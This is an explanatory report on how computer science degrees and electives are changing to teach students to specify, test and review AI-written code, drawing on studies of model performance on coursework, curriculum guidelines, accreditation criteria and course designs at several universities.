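# How computer science courses are changing to teach the checking of AI-generated work

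## What does it mean to check AI-written code, and why did courses have to change?

Computer science courses have long taught programming by having students write programs. AI systems can now write those programs, and they produce most routine code in the software industry. Universities and bootcamps (short, intensive courses that prepare people for programming jobs) are therefore changing what they teach and grade. In the new courses, students write less code and spend more time specifying, testing, reading and explaining AI-written code. Much of this work is verification, which means finding out whether a piece of work does what it should by testing it, reading it or proving something about it.

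### What checking a program involves

The Rainfall problem, an old beginners' exercise, is enough to show the main forms of checking. The student writes a program that averages a list of rainfall readings, ignoring invalid ones such as negative numbers.

- A specification is a statement of what a program must do, separate from the program itself. Here it might read: return the average of all readings of zero or more, and return zero if there are none.
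- A unit test is a small automatic check that one part of a program gives the expected output for a chosen input. For the readings 2, 4 and −1, the program should return 3.
- Code review is reading someone else's code change to judge whether to accept it. A reviewer might notice that the program divides by the number of valid readings, even when that number is zero.
- Debugging is finding the cause of a failure and repairing it. The program crashes on an empty list, and the programmer traces the crash to that division.
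- Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification. The proof covers every possible list of readings, including lists that nobody thought to try.

Unit tests take little effort, but they are easy to trust too much because they cover only the inputs that somebody chose. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, wrote 50 solutions to each of seven wordings of the Rainfall problem. The 350 programs scored close to 50% on average across ten test cases, and they did badly on lists with no valid readings. A student who tried only an ordinary list could easily have accepted a program with that fault. A formal proof would not depend on chosen inputs, but it would show only that a program meets its specification. If the specification doesn't cover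 empty lists, the proof won't show that the program handles them correctly.

How much a person has to check also depends on how much the AI does alone. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in November 2022, returned text, so a student pasted in an assignment, copied the answer into an editor, ran it, and pasted any error message back into the chat. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes code over many steps with little human input. It opens a project's files, edits several of them, runs the program and its tests, and uses the error messages to try again.

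In 2023 researchers still had to build that loop around the model. Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on programming projects, passing the automatic grader's comments back to it and resubmitting until it had full marks or stopped changing its answer. They cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT solved 75.5% of 184 beginners' bioinformatics exercises at the first attempt and 97.3% with feedback.

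An agent that tests its own work leaves fewer obvious failures for a person to find, but more code to read. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may repeat any mistake it made in understanding the task, so the program can pass every test and still be wrong.

### The degree before 2022

A typical degree began with CS1, the name for the first university programming course. One popular way of teaching it, which Denny and colleagues describe as evidence-based, gave students many small programs to write. For example, a Finnish course in 2020 asked beginners to write a function that takes the name of a musical note and a pitch number, such as G and 4, and returns G4. Teachers or automatic graders then marked the programs. An automatic grader is a set of unit tests written by the teacher. The student uploads a program, the software runs it on the teacher's inputs, and the marks depend on how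 many outputs are right. Students in such courses encountered tests constantly, but mostly ones that someone else had written to mark their work.

Computer science programs taught testing and code review mainly in later courses on software engineering. Denny and colleagues write that teachers of introductory courses "have long told themselves" that students would learn about testing and security afterwards. The official guidelines were more ambitious. According to Eaton and Epstein's *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, two professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, have issued joint curriculum guidelines roughly every decade. The edition before the latest, CS2023, came out in 2013 and set out 43 first-year classroom hours of Software Development Fundamentals. Ten of those hours went to a unit on development methods, which covered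 unit testing, code reviews, debugging strategies and the concept of a specification. Students were expected to review their own code against a checklist and take part in a small team review.

But those ten hours also had to cover documentation, programming style and the use of libraries. The later software engineering part, ACM's *SE*, included only four hours on verification and validation (validation means checking that the program is what its users needed). Those four hours were in a second tier of core material that a degree could partly omit. Formal methods, which include formal verification, were optional.

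University syllabi show much the same pattern. *What Do CS1 Syllabi Reveal About Our Expectations of Introductory Programming Students?* (Becker and Fitzpatrick, 2019) examined 234 CS1 syllabi, half of them American, found by searching the websites of 916 universities in 2016–17. Testing and debugging, counted as one topic, appeared in 45% of the syllabi, and writing programs in 46%. Program comprehension appeared in fewer than 16%, and code review is not on the paper's list of topics. A syllabus shows that a course mentioned testing, not how much of it students did, so the 45% probably overstates how many courses taught students to test and debug well. Still, the syllabi show that beginners' courses did not ignore testing, but mostly left out judging code that someone else had written.

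### Why a working program counted as evidence

Much of the grade in such courses depended on work done at home. This was reasonable as long as students could hardly get a working program without working it out themselves. Cheating was possible but risky. Similarity-checking software was good at catching students who copied and altered a classmate's program, and paying a stranger cost money, left a trail of messages, and exposed the student to blackmail. Michael Kölling, one of the computing teachers interviewed for *The Robots are Here* (2023), a report on AI in computing education, said that teachers took the written work as a proxy for the intellectual work behind it.

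A working program was never a very good sign that a student understood it. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) point out in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* that students can pass the tests by reusing a template they don't understand, by trial and error, or by plagiarising. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) tried to measure the problem in the Finnish course with the musical notes, an open online course for working adults. They asked students short questions about a program right after it was submitted. Nearly everyone could name the two inputs of their own function, but a third could not explain where the values of those inputs came from. About one student in three struggled with the questions overall, and correct answers correlated more strongly with later success in the course than a correct program did.

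*Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen, 2023) describes a replication that used Rainfall itself in a follow-on course for engineering students. Although 90% of the students solved the problem, 27% of the students got at least one deliberately simple question about their own working program wrong.

Even before AI could write code, a working program was weak evidence of understanding. It did usually show that a student had spent some hours on the problem, even if they had blundered into the solution. With code-writing models, students can get a solution without spending those hours, at almost no cost and without an accomplice. Denny and colleagues note that similarity checkers often miss these solutions because they vary from one request to the next. Kölling concluded that written work is "no longer evidence of intellectual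 work having happened".

### From Codex to the 2026 re-test

How far this reaches depends on how well the models do on real coursework. The early results are out of date, but they show how little time teachers had to react. Denny and colleagues gave Codex the questions from two Python exams that 71 CS1 students had taken in 2020. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), which reviews early studies, reports that Codex solved 43.5% of the questions on its first try. With repeated attempts, and the same penalties for wrong submissions that the students had faced, it scored 78.5% and 78.0% on the two exams, which would have ranked it 17th in the class.

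In early 2023, AI models still failed some programming courses. *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (2023) tested OpenAI's models on 599 exercises from three Python courses and found scores below 70% even on entry-level modules. Within months, Savelka and colleagues repeated the work with GPT-4. It scored 84% on the multiple-choice questions, up from 37.5% for GPT-3 and about 65% for GPT-3.5. It also passed every graded test in the two courses that set a pass mark of 70%.

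The models were making similar progress on more advanced material in the same months. For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), Bordt and von Luxburg copied ChatGPT's answers to an algorithms exam onto paper by hand, and graders marked them blind alongside those of 200 students. ChatGPT narrowly passed with 20.5 points out of 40, and GPT-4 would have matched the average student.

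The most recent measurement on ordinary coursework comes from *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026), which used a first-year course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The course teaches object-oriented programming, which organises a program as interacting objects that combine data with the operations on it. It follows a first course in Python, uses Java, and enrols about 300 students a year. Its main assessments are two programming tests, in which students write a complete small program in 105 minutes, and a one-hour exam of mostly short questions about concepts.

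The researchers surveyed the students and picked the five chat tools they used most. Four were free versions, and the fifth, Microsoft's M365 Copilot, came free with a university account. They pasted in the original tasks, in Estonian, with no added instructions, and kept only the first reply. The course instructor marked the replies by the rules that applied to students, including a zero for any program that does not compile, meaning that Java cannot translate it into a form the computer can run. Each tool took three versions of each programming test and ten exam questions on each topic. The researchers had put ChatGPT and Copilot through the same tasks a year earlier, in Lepp and Kaimre (2025), in *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?*, which allows a comparison over time. The average scores were:

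| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15 | 31.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 30.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16 | 29.49 |
| ChatGPT, a year earlier | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 |
| Copilot, a year earlier | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 |
| Students | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.9 |

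The paper's abstract claims that every system beat the average student, which is true of the exam, but on the programming tests Copilot and Claude each fell below the student average once. Each time, the cause was a single program that did not compile. Copilot had mishandled a quotation mark and Claude had left out an import line. With these errors fixed, the programs would have earned 15 and 16 points, respectively. A compiler reports such errors immediately, and students could run and debug their programs during the test, but the researchers graded the chat tools on one untested reply. A coding agent, which runs the code it writes, would very probably have fixed both errors.

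The tools did better on whole programs than on short questions about concepts. All five wrongly claimed that interfaces (lists of operations that a class promises to provide) cannot contain constants, and several confused the rules for abstract classes (partly finished classes that other classes complete). On questions that required reading a picture, Gemini averaged 0.8 points out of 2. Lepp and Kaimre observe that many of these errors resemble well-known novice misconceptions. If so, the beginners most likely to need the tools' help are also the least likely to notice these errors.

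The tools also used Java features that the course had not taught, so a student could hand in a program that the course had not prepared them to explain.

The results come from one course, and each tool answered each task only once, so a gap of half a point between two tools means little. If anything, the scores underestimate what a student can get from AI, because the Tartu homework comes with automated feedback and unlimited resubmission, most of the tools were free versions much weaker than their makers' strongest models, and none was working as an agent. A student who pastes in the question and understands none of it can now expect an above-average mark.

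That left courses to work out what to teach, now that a machine can do the exercises CS1 was built on, and how to know that a student has learned it. Solving one problem does not solve the other. A department can bring back supervised exams, or hold oral code reviews (graded conversations in which students explain and defend the code they submitted), and still teach the 2013 syllabus. It can also rebuild the syllabus around testing and reviewing AI-written code but set the reviews as homework, which a model can write as easily as it wrote the program.

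## What do curriculum guidelines and departments now ask for?

Several groups shape the computer science curriculum. In the United States, professional societies publish guidelines, which departments can follow or ignore. Departments that want their degrees accredited must meet the accreditor's written criteria. Each department's faculty decide which courses students must pass and what those courses contain, usually with the approval of a university committee.

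So far, the strongest calls for teaching students to check AI-written code have come from people who cannot require it. Current accreditation criteria do not mention AI, and departments' published plans focus more on when students may use AI than on how they should check its work.

### What CS2023 predicted

The ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) produced the current guidelines, CS2023. The guidelines include a short ACM chapter, *Generative AI and the Curriculum*, which gives guesses about what AI will change in each subject.

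For beginners' courses, the drafters expected students to learn to program less by writing programs and more by "prompting, comprehending, verifying, editing, modifying, adapting, and testing code". They thought reading programs and breaking problems into parts would get more attention. They reasoned that AI can write simple programs but the user is still responsible for making sure they are correct, so students would still have to learn to write programs, if only to be able to check them. The drafters offered no evidence that checking programs requires learning to write them, and departments now disagree about this in practice.

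The drafters applied the same idea to later courses. A student in an algorithms course should be able to judge whether an AI's solution balances speed and memory sensibly. A student who gets a database query from an AI should be able to validate its results. In software engineering, the drafters expected more work on design and code comprehension and perhaps less hands-on programming. They also expected AI to improve at code review and at proving programs correct, so AI would do some of the checking too.

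These were forecasts. The chapter set no classroom hours for any of this, and its drafters called how to teach programming with AI "an open question".

In February 2026, four computing educators and practitioners held an 80-minute session at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large annual conference on computing education, to discuss what the CS2023 guidelines should now change in content, teaching methods, assessment and policy. Kumar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026), who ran the session, conceded in *Computer Science Curricula CS2023 Revisited in Light of Generative AI* that the designers of CS2023 "could at best speculate" about AI's effects when they published it. The session did not revise the guidelines, and departments still consult the 2023 text, which people have downloaded more than 300,000 times. At the societies' usual pace, a full replacement could be years away.

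### What the accreditor requires

ABET accredits computing degrees in the United States and elsewhere. Its rules for the current academic year, *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026*, list topics that a degree must cover and leave the choice of courses to the department. The computing topics are the techniques, skills and tools needed for practice, security and privacy, the effects of computing on society, and a comprehensive project. Graduates must also be able to "design, implement, and evaluate" a solution to a computing problem. A department could count checking AI-written code towards that requirement, but it doesn't have to.

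In July 2026 ABET's computing commission backed a proposal to add the words "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the criteria's line on techniques, skills and tools. The wording appears in *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) from CSAB, the society that leads on computing within ABET. The proposal is open to comment for a year, and CSAB expects a final decision at ABET's governance meeting in autumn 2027. ABET approved its previous changes to the general criteria in October 2025 and, according to CSAB, applied them to reviews starting in autumn 2026. On the same schedule, the AI wording would apply to reviews starting in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

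Even then it might change little, because a department could satisfy "responsible use" with lessons on plagiarism and privacy, though the phrase could also mean testing what a model writes. The commission's proposed rewording of the computer science criteria, which apply on top of the general ones, includes nothing on AI or testing.

A separate set of criteria, for degrees with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in their names, is further along. A final vote was due on 6 November 2026, and if approved, the criteria will take effect in autumn 2027. They would require graduates to be able to design, implement and evaluate AI-based solutions. This requirement is about building AI systems, not checking the code they write. ABET has said it will not prescribe whether or how programs govern the use of AI in their teaching.

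### The case for specification and verification

*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (Lee, Boonprakong and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for reorganising the degree around checking. The white paper reports on two workshops that the National University of Singapore and Google ran in Singapore. Thirty academics and industry practitioners met for three days in November 2025, and 60 students and recent graduates met for a day in January 2026.

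Both groups wanted to keep algorithms, data structures and mathematics, because people need this theory to check and debug what an AI produces. The students added debugging, operating systems and networking to the list. Lee and colleagues give less importance to drills in syntax (the grammar of a programming language), memorising libraries of ready-made code, and even the choice of programming language. The academics wanted more weight on abstraction, verification, and taking responsibility for the systems one builds.

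Lee and colleagues describe verification as a spectrum from code review and testing at the informal end to formal verification at the strict end. The middle includes static analysis, in which software inspects a program without running it, and type systems, which are a programming language's rules about what kind of data each part of a program can handle. Lee and colleagues note that CS2023 does not explicitly present this range as something graduates should master.

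Lee and colleagues argue that degrees used to concentrate on turning ideas into code because that was slow, skilled work. If an AI can do it with little effort, people are left with deciding what a program should do and checking whether it does it. They call the ability to specify and verify "arguably the most durable technical skill" that a graduate can have. They add that manual review cannot keep up with the volume of AI-written code, whereas machine-checked proof can scale. They also see proof as a partial answer to the lack of accountability in software. Civil engineers formally sign off designs, but software has no equivalent, and it is easier to establish whether code meets its specification than whether somebody reviewed it well enough.

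They cite a study by He and colleagues as evidence that checking has become a bottleneck. The study looked at open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. The projects sped up for a while, but their code became more complex and static analysis tools kept raising more warnings. This is a good reason to want more checking, but much weaker evidence for any particular way of teaching it, since the study was about software projects and not students.

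Lee and colleagues suggest reassuring anxious students that machines "cannot yet prove" their code correct, but this is already out of date. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of very hard theorems, and the white paper itself mentions that language models are starting to help with proofs about programs. This weakens the case for teaching students to write proofs by hand more than the case for teaching specification, because even when an AI writes the proof, somebody has to notice gaps in the specification, such as the empty-list case in Rainfall.

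The workshops produced several proposals for teaching this:

- In the first two years, students would write preconditions and postconditions, which are statements of what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. For Rainfall, a postcondition might be that the result is never negative.
- Students would also get a finished program and work backwards to its specification.
- In later years, students would have an AI generate code and then check it with static analysis, formal verification or property-based testing, which means checking a general rule about a program's outputs on many automatically generated inputs.
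- Teachers would add small exercises, which the academics called breadcrumbs, to courses that already exist, so that a department would not have to redesign its whole degree.

The academics preferred formats that instructors design, while the students wanted more freedom to choose real problems. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the package. The participants volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI than most teachers and students. Google, which sells AI coding tools, paid for the workshops. Lee and colleagues also observe that neither workshop clearly distinguished reviewing and testing code from the more formal methods, so participants who agreed that graduates need "verification" may have had very different courses in mind.

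### Assignments that allow AI but require checking

Memari and Rudolph, who teach at Utah Valley University, offer a framework for single assignments in *The Capability Ladder* (2026). It sorts what a student might build with AI into five levels by how much the system does alone. The first level is a trigger, such as a submitted form that starts a process. The second is an automation, such as a confirmation email sent when the form is submitted. The third is a workflow, in which the system collects data, validates it, sends it to the right person and logs the result. The fourth is an AI agent that, for instance, summarises requests and flags uncertain ones for a person to review. The fifth is a team of agents in which one gathers information, another drafts, a third checks quality, and a human approves the result.

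Students must supply more evidence of supervision as the system does more. For a simple automation, they need only submit a rule, a test case and a before-and-after result. For an agent, they submit sample outputs and a checklist of how they verified them, and state the point at which a human has to approve. For a team of agents, they add a log of what each agent did and a risk analysis.

Memari and Rudolph also give an example assignment for each of five kinds of course. The grade for each assignment depends on the student's checking and judgment as well as the finished product.

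| Course | What AI may do | What the student must do |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory programming | Write a first draft of the code | Hand in the prompts, explain two errors the AI made, write tests, and complete a short live debugging task |
| Software engineering | Suggest code-review comments | Decide which to accept, justify rejections, and run automated tests |
| Data science | Produce outputs under two different strategies | Compare them, analyse the errors, and document the model's limits |
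| Cybersecurity | Write code | Look for vulnerabilities, misuse risks and insecure assumptions |
| Final-year project | Form part of a workflow or agent system | Submit a design, a test plan and a governance report, and demonstrate the system |

The introductory assignment assumes that the AI will make at least two errors, but Gemini lost no marks on the Tartu programming tests. On a typical beginners' exercise, a student may therefore have no errors to explain. AI could also write the explanations and the tests, so only the live debugging task would be hard for a student to hand over to it. For the same reason, Memari and Rudolph recommend spot-checking 20–40% of students with two- to three-minute oral defences.

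Their pilot was an elective for about 80 computing and business students over two semesters, starting in autumn 2025, and did not try these five assignments. It had no programming prerequisite. Teams built workflows and agents for regional companies on a no-code platform, which lets users assemble a system without programming. Business students reached the top two levels without having taken programming. That is encouraging if the aim is to let more people build such systems, but Memari and Rudolph had no comparison group and did not measure how many of the agents' mistakes students caught. They call the pilot exploratory and list the hazards of no-code tools, including that students may not understand what the system is doing and may trust it too much.

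### What departments have changed

There seems to be no survey of how many departments have changed their requirements. Memari and Rudolph write only that institutions have responded "unevenly", with some rebuilding courses around the newest tools and others keeping their existing curriculum.

The University of Oregon's *Preparing CS Majors for the AI Era* is one of the more specific published plans. It keeps the existing goals for the first year. Students in the three beginning programming courses learn to write code without AI, because the department wants them to fully absorb concepts such as variables and loops before they go further. The main change comes in the second year, in CS322, which the department revised in autumn 2025 so that students start without AI, then use it as a programming partner, and finally manage it while it writes programs. In the third and fourth years, the use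 of AI depends on the subject, and several senior courses, including software engineering and computer graphics, now make substantial use of AI-assisted development.

Oregon's faculty also voted unanimously to update all classes with AI in mind. For some classes, this means adding paper assessments or coding demonstrations, so a first-year course can keep its goals but change how it grades. The graphics course had four-hour coding labs without AI in the first half of the term and AI-assisted projects in the second. Students who objected to AI could do the projects without it.

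The Oregon plan is mainly about using AI to build software. Its stated aims do not include testing, code review or specification, although students who manage an AI in CS322 presumably have to check what it writes. The department also planned a spring 2026 class on an open-source program of more than a million lines, which would give students plenty of practice reading other people's code.

Other departments disagree about whether students should use generative AI in their first year. BYU-Idaho also makes students wait, as the title of its *Why Computer Science Students Spend Two Semesters Learning to Code* (2026) suggests. The University of Illinois Chicago says it plans to split its foundational courses into two tracks. In one, Early AI Integration, students will use generative AI from the start. If the department gives both groups the same tests later in the degree, it could produce a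 comparison the field needs.

The changes closest to the white paper's proposals are at the University of Iowa and Rutgers. Iowa faculty used the ACM guidelines to revise the required classes for majors. The revision will add more formal ideas of program correctness to CS I, the first course, and reduce the number of theory classes. Rutgers' *Spring 2027 and Beyond* describes a new introductory sequence. One course emphasises testing, debugging and explaining code, together with "critical AI literacy", but does not count towards the computer science major. The next, CS121, covers design, testing and debugging.

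Some well-known departments have published less. The technology news site TechSpot reported in July 2025 that Carnegie Mellon's faculty would meet that summer to reconsider the curriculum, while individual professors still decided whether students could use AI. Carnegie Mellon does not appear to have published a department-wide plan since. The University of Victoria in Canada was only launching its largest curriculum revision in recent memory when it announced the changes in May 2026 (*UVic's Department of Computer Science Announces Sweeping Curriculum Overhaul*, 2026).

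Some universities have also adopted AI requirements outside computer science. Purdue now has an AI graduation requirement and Ohio State an AI fluency requirement, according to an Associated Press story in the Taylorville Daily News, *At colleges, the AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science*. These requirements cover general familiarity with AI, and a student could meet them without checking a computer program.

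## What do students do in courses and bootcamps built around coding agents?

Changing a required course usually takes a committee's approval, so teachers have moved faster in electives. Since 2025 several universities have offered electives in which a coding agent writes most or all of the code while students direct it and check its output. Bootcamps and free online programmes now offer courses with similar titles, although some are mainly about building AI products.

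Adding a unit to an existing course takes less work than creating a new one. Columbia University's elective in object-oriented programming, COMS 3107, emphasises code quality and design patterns (standard solutions to common design problems). *Adapting Computer Science Education to a Changing Tech Landscape* (Young, 2025) reports that from autumn 2025 its students would also assess AI-generated code for correctness, efficiency and design, and use AI to improve existing code. The course already taught students to recognise good code, so the unit has them apply that skill to AI-generated code. Columbia announced the unit at the start of that semester, before there were any results.

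In electives built around coding agents, students have a working program within minutes and then have to find out what is wrong with it.

### Reviewing and testing at Brown

Brown University ran Agentic Studio in spring 2026. On the *Agentic Studio* page, the instructors Kathi Fisler, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Michael Littman call it "a research project masquerading as a course". They knew how to use coding agents, but they were drawing on decades of experience that beginners lack, and experts tend not to notice which parts of their knowledge they are using. To find out what near-beginners need, they looked for students who had programmed only a little. About 80 people applied for roughly 20 places, according to Brown University's *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026).

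The first project was Tetris, the video game of falling blocks. Students in one of Brown's beginners' courses have long programmed it by hand, which normally takes more than a week, but an agent does it in seconds. So in the second class the students asked the agent for a version in which the pieces rise from the bottom of the screen. "Now Claude starts making mistakes," Fisler said of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One student, Michael Pantano, found that his game "kind of worked" but was full of small errors. Another, Advay Bajaj, noticed that Claude's code often ran well enough but would be hard to extend later.

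Upside-down Tetris is a good exercise because students know how the game should behave and can see when it doesn't. But it depends on the AI making mistakes, as Memari and Rudolph's introductory assignment does, and a better model may build the game correctly on the first try.

Brown University's *For Visitors* (2026) describes a course class by class. In the third class, students reviewed a finished Tetris program and wrote their first testing plans. They then built an airport weather application and assessed one another's tests against a rubric. In another class, they compared AI-written programs for running a tournament. Some of the prompts used only what a student knows after CS1, and others used more advanced knowledge, so students could see how much the program depended on what the prompt's writer knew to ask for.

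The longest unit was about a graduation checker, a program that decides whether a student has met the requirements for Brown's computer science degree. It went through these stages:

1. Students designed the program, then criticised one another's designs in the roles of designer, manager and client.
2. They revised the designs and had the program built.
3. They practised with a code-review rubric on an online shop, watched an instructor review the same code, and reviewed their classmates' graduation checkers.
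4. In an event called TestFest, the instructors ran every student's program against every student's tests.
5. Students analysed the results.

The last stage is difficult because when a program fails a classmate's test, the program may be wrong, the test may be wrong, or the two students may have read the degree rules differently. Someone has to check the rules to decide which. TestFest makes it less likely that a program and its tests share a mistake, but they still could, because all the students were using Claude.

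The instructors spent the summer of 2026 analysing the journals and chat transcripts that students handed in with their code. So far they report that most students took up testing and good design habits, and that students found the peer reviews and group critiques very useful. A majority worried that they did not understand their own code, and most thought beginners would learn less if introductory courses used agents. The later projects took longer than planned, partly because students ran into the usage limits of their $20-a-month Claude plans, and the instructors cut some of the work.

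These are the instructors' own summaries of a small group of volunteers, and they do not include a count of the faults that students found or missed. The course was also heavily staffed, with three professors for about 20 students. In autumn 2026 Brown put some agent projects into an experimental beginners' section, CSCI 0111E. The instructors expected that training teaching assistants to review code and designs would be part of the difficulty.

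### Specifications that change at Texas

Emmett Witchel's course at the University of Texas at Austin, *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), is for much more experienced students, who must have taken a course on computer systems or have an equivalent background. The course describes using an agent as a form of technical writing that students can practise. They learn to divide a problem into "what you specify, what you delegate, and what you verify".

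About 30% of class time goes to agents and how they work, and 25% to computer systems, including how programs recover from crashes and cope with many users at once. Software engineering gets 20%. After a warm-up to set up their tools, students have four large homeworks, which they can do alone or in pairs:

- They build a search engine for email from a written specification. Then the specification changes, and the program has to survive crashes and handle searches while the mail is changing.
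- They write a program that ranks hidden Turing machines (simple abstract computers) by how long each one runs, with only a small computing budget.
- They build an index that many tasks can use at once, race it against a baseline, prototype two different designs, and use the evidence to produce a final one.
- They extract tables from PDF files in a form that a person can audit, first from controlled examples and then from real research papers.

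An agent can write all of this code, but each task gives the student a way to test it, such as comparing its speed with a baseline or deliberately causing a crash. The student can then find serious faults without reading every line. Changing the specification halfway through also helps, because a program that merely passed the first tests may be hard to adapt.

The second homework ends with a code review. Each student or pair proposes a change to a classmate's project by opening a pull request, then reviews the pull request they receive. A student who doesn't turn up scores zero for the round, because a classmate is left with nothing to review.

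Witchel expects students to use AI for all the homework but bans it from quizzes. Most classes end with a five-minute quiz, and on the day a homework is due, each student also takes a seven-minute quiz on it, even if they worked in a pair. For the final project, students demonstrate and defend their software live in a slot of about 20 minutes. A narrow project with strong independent evidence that it works can earn full marks, but more features, code or prompts can't make up for missing evidence.

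Witchel asks people to keep advice on the class discussion forum vague, because one specific hint may be all an agent needs to finish the work. The university provides Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (the coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name), but he concedes that students who pay for bigger subscriptions have an advantage. The last project presentations were due on 4 December 2026, so it is too early for published results.

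### Building without writing code at Carnegie Mellon

Andrew Begel and Austin Henley first taught Carnegie Mellon's AI Tools for Software Development in autumn 2025. The course has no formal prerequisites, but students should expect Python and some software setup (Begel and Henley, *Syllabus*, 2025). *Students Put AI Coding Tools to the Test* (Williams, 2025) reports that on the first day the class built something like Instagram in 13 minutes without anyone writing a line of code. Begel told students that they would write no code themselves all semester. If the AI wrote faulty code, they would have to read it and tell the AI how to fix it.

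That rule gives students a reason to read code, since they have to diagnose a problem before they can give the AI a precise instruction. But a student can also paste the error message back and ask the AI to try again. Other activities in the course make this harder to do unnoticed. The course's *Overview* describes a two-week cycle of pair work, short lectures, a 500-word essay, presentations, and "mob programming", in which the class calls out ideas to a student at the front, who turns them into instructions for the AI.

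Teams of two or three spend the semester on a web application. *17-316/616* (2025), the course's schedule, divides the work into seven milestones: requirements, development specifications, front end (what the user sees), back end (the software and data behind it), testing, deployment, and a final demonstration with a postmortem. In late October, after a class titled "Making an LLM Obey", the teams had to redo their specifications. They had already used them to build the front and back ends, so they probably knew better what the specifications had left out.

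Begel and Henley do not appear to have published an evaluation of the course. Michael Hilton, who leads education in their department, described the pitch for it as "We don't really know what we're doing", and said that if they waited ten years for a settled method, it would be too late for many students. The design has already spread to the University of Memphis, where *COMP 4991 ST* (2026) has the same title and course description.

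### Test coverage and written decisions at Northwestern

Northwestern University's ten-week course had 28 students, who were graduate students and advanced undergraduates who had taken data structures and algorithms. Its instructor and one of his students presented the course at the AI conference AAAI 2026. Bardach and Murrah (2025) write in *Bridging the Skills Gap* that students should spend their first two years learning to program before taking a course like this.

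In the first assignment, students used AI to write three functions that passed a supplied set of tests, then to write tests for a small program, and finally to speed up and tidy some bad code. In the second, they repaired two faulty scripts. The instructor, Hamilton Murrah, chose obvious errors for one and, for the other, errors that an AI tool was less likely to spot at once. Students then worked in pairs on a basic copy of the social network X, building the back end, front end and database separately before connecting them.

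Each pair also had to write tests that met targets for coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. The targets were 80% for the back end, 60% for the front end and 50% for the combined application. Coverage is easy to measure but a poor guide to how good the tests are. In the Rainfall exercise, a single test on the readings 2, 4 and −1 could run every line of the program, for 100% coverage, and still miss the crash on an empty list.

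The architecture documents were probably a better check. For each part of the project, students had to explain every design decision and the alternatives they had rejected. These documents were the only work Murrah asked them to do without AI. He also called on teams without warning during class and challenged their choices.

Students liked the course. All 28 completed a survey in which their ratings of statements about its value averaged 6.32 out of 7, and 27 said it had made them more confident about using AI tools in real development. Seventeen students filled in the university's evaluation, where the score for intellectual challenge was between 3 and 4 out of 6. Bardach and Murrah consider this appropriate for a course about learning tools. One student concluded that AI is only helpful for coding things "when you already know how to do them", and another struggled throughout because they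 lacked experience. Murrah would now make the prerequisites more explicit.

Bardach and Murrah also write that the course turned students' casual experiments with AI into deliberate and ethical use. The surveys can't show that, because they collected opinions and did not test what students could do. Extra confidence helps only if students have also become better at noticing mistakes.

### How much of the grade depends on unaided work

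Three of the courses publish how they divide up the grade.

| Course | What counts towards the grade | Work that students must do without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Homework 58%, final project 29%, end-of-class quizzes 12%, completing the course evaluation 1% | All quizzes, including those on the homework |
| Carnegie Mellon | In-class activities 46%, project 42%, essays 12% | The essays |
| Northwestern | Coding assignments 50%, final project 20%, interview with somebody in the industry 20%, participation 10% | The architecture documents |

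In all three, most of the marks come from work that an agent can help with. This is deliberate, since students are supposed to be learning to use agents, but a good project mark may reflect the quality of the agent.

Some of the unaided work is also easier to cheat on than the rest. Students at Carnegie Mellon write their essays as homework, so the ban on AI depends on their honesty. The Texas quizzes take place in class, but they last only a few minutes. Witchel and Murrah both question students live, which makes cheating harder. Christian Kästner, who teaches Machine Learning in Production at Carnegie Mellon, no longer relies on anything done at home to test understanding (Kästner, 2026, *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*).

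### What students checked when a deadline was close

The best record of what students do with agents is *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026), a study carried out in September and October 2026 in an elective at a Latin American university. For the first assignment, students worked in pairs and had one week to write an application of at least 100,000 lines of code with agents and publish it. Thirty-six students handed it in, most of them close to graduating.

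The assignment followed spec-driven development, a method in which a person writes a specification before the agent writes any code. The specification has to include acceptance criteria, which are conditions that somebody can check, such as "a customer cannot book a court that is already taken". The person then approves a plan and a list of tasks, and the agent works through them. The method is popular with teachers as well as software companies because the person keeps control of the decisions and leaves only the coding to the agent. MIT's *Syllabus* for an autumn 2026 course includes a week on "specs before prompts".

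Most of the students also left the decisions to the agents. Pinto and colleagues found 277 specifications in the projects' complete histories. Agents had added 69% of them, students had marked only three as handwritten, and the rest had no declared origin. One student's whole instruction was "you can write the spec". The agents' specifications were longer than those with no declared origin, and more of them had acceptance criteria (91% compared with 73%). Grading specifications on length and structure would therefore have rewarded the students who delegated them.

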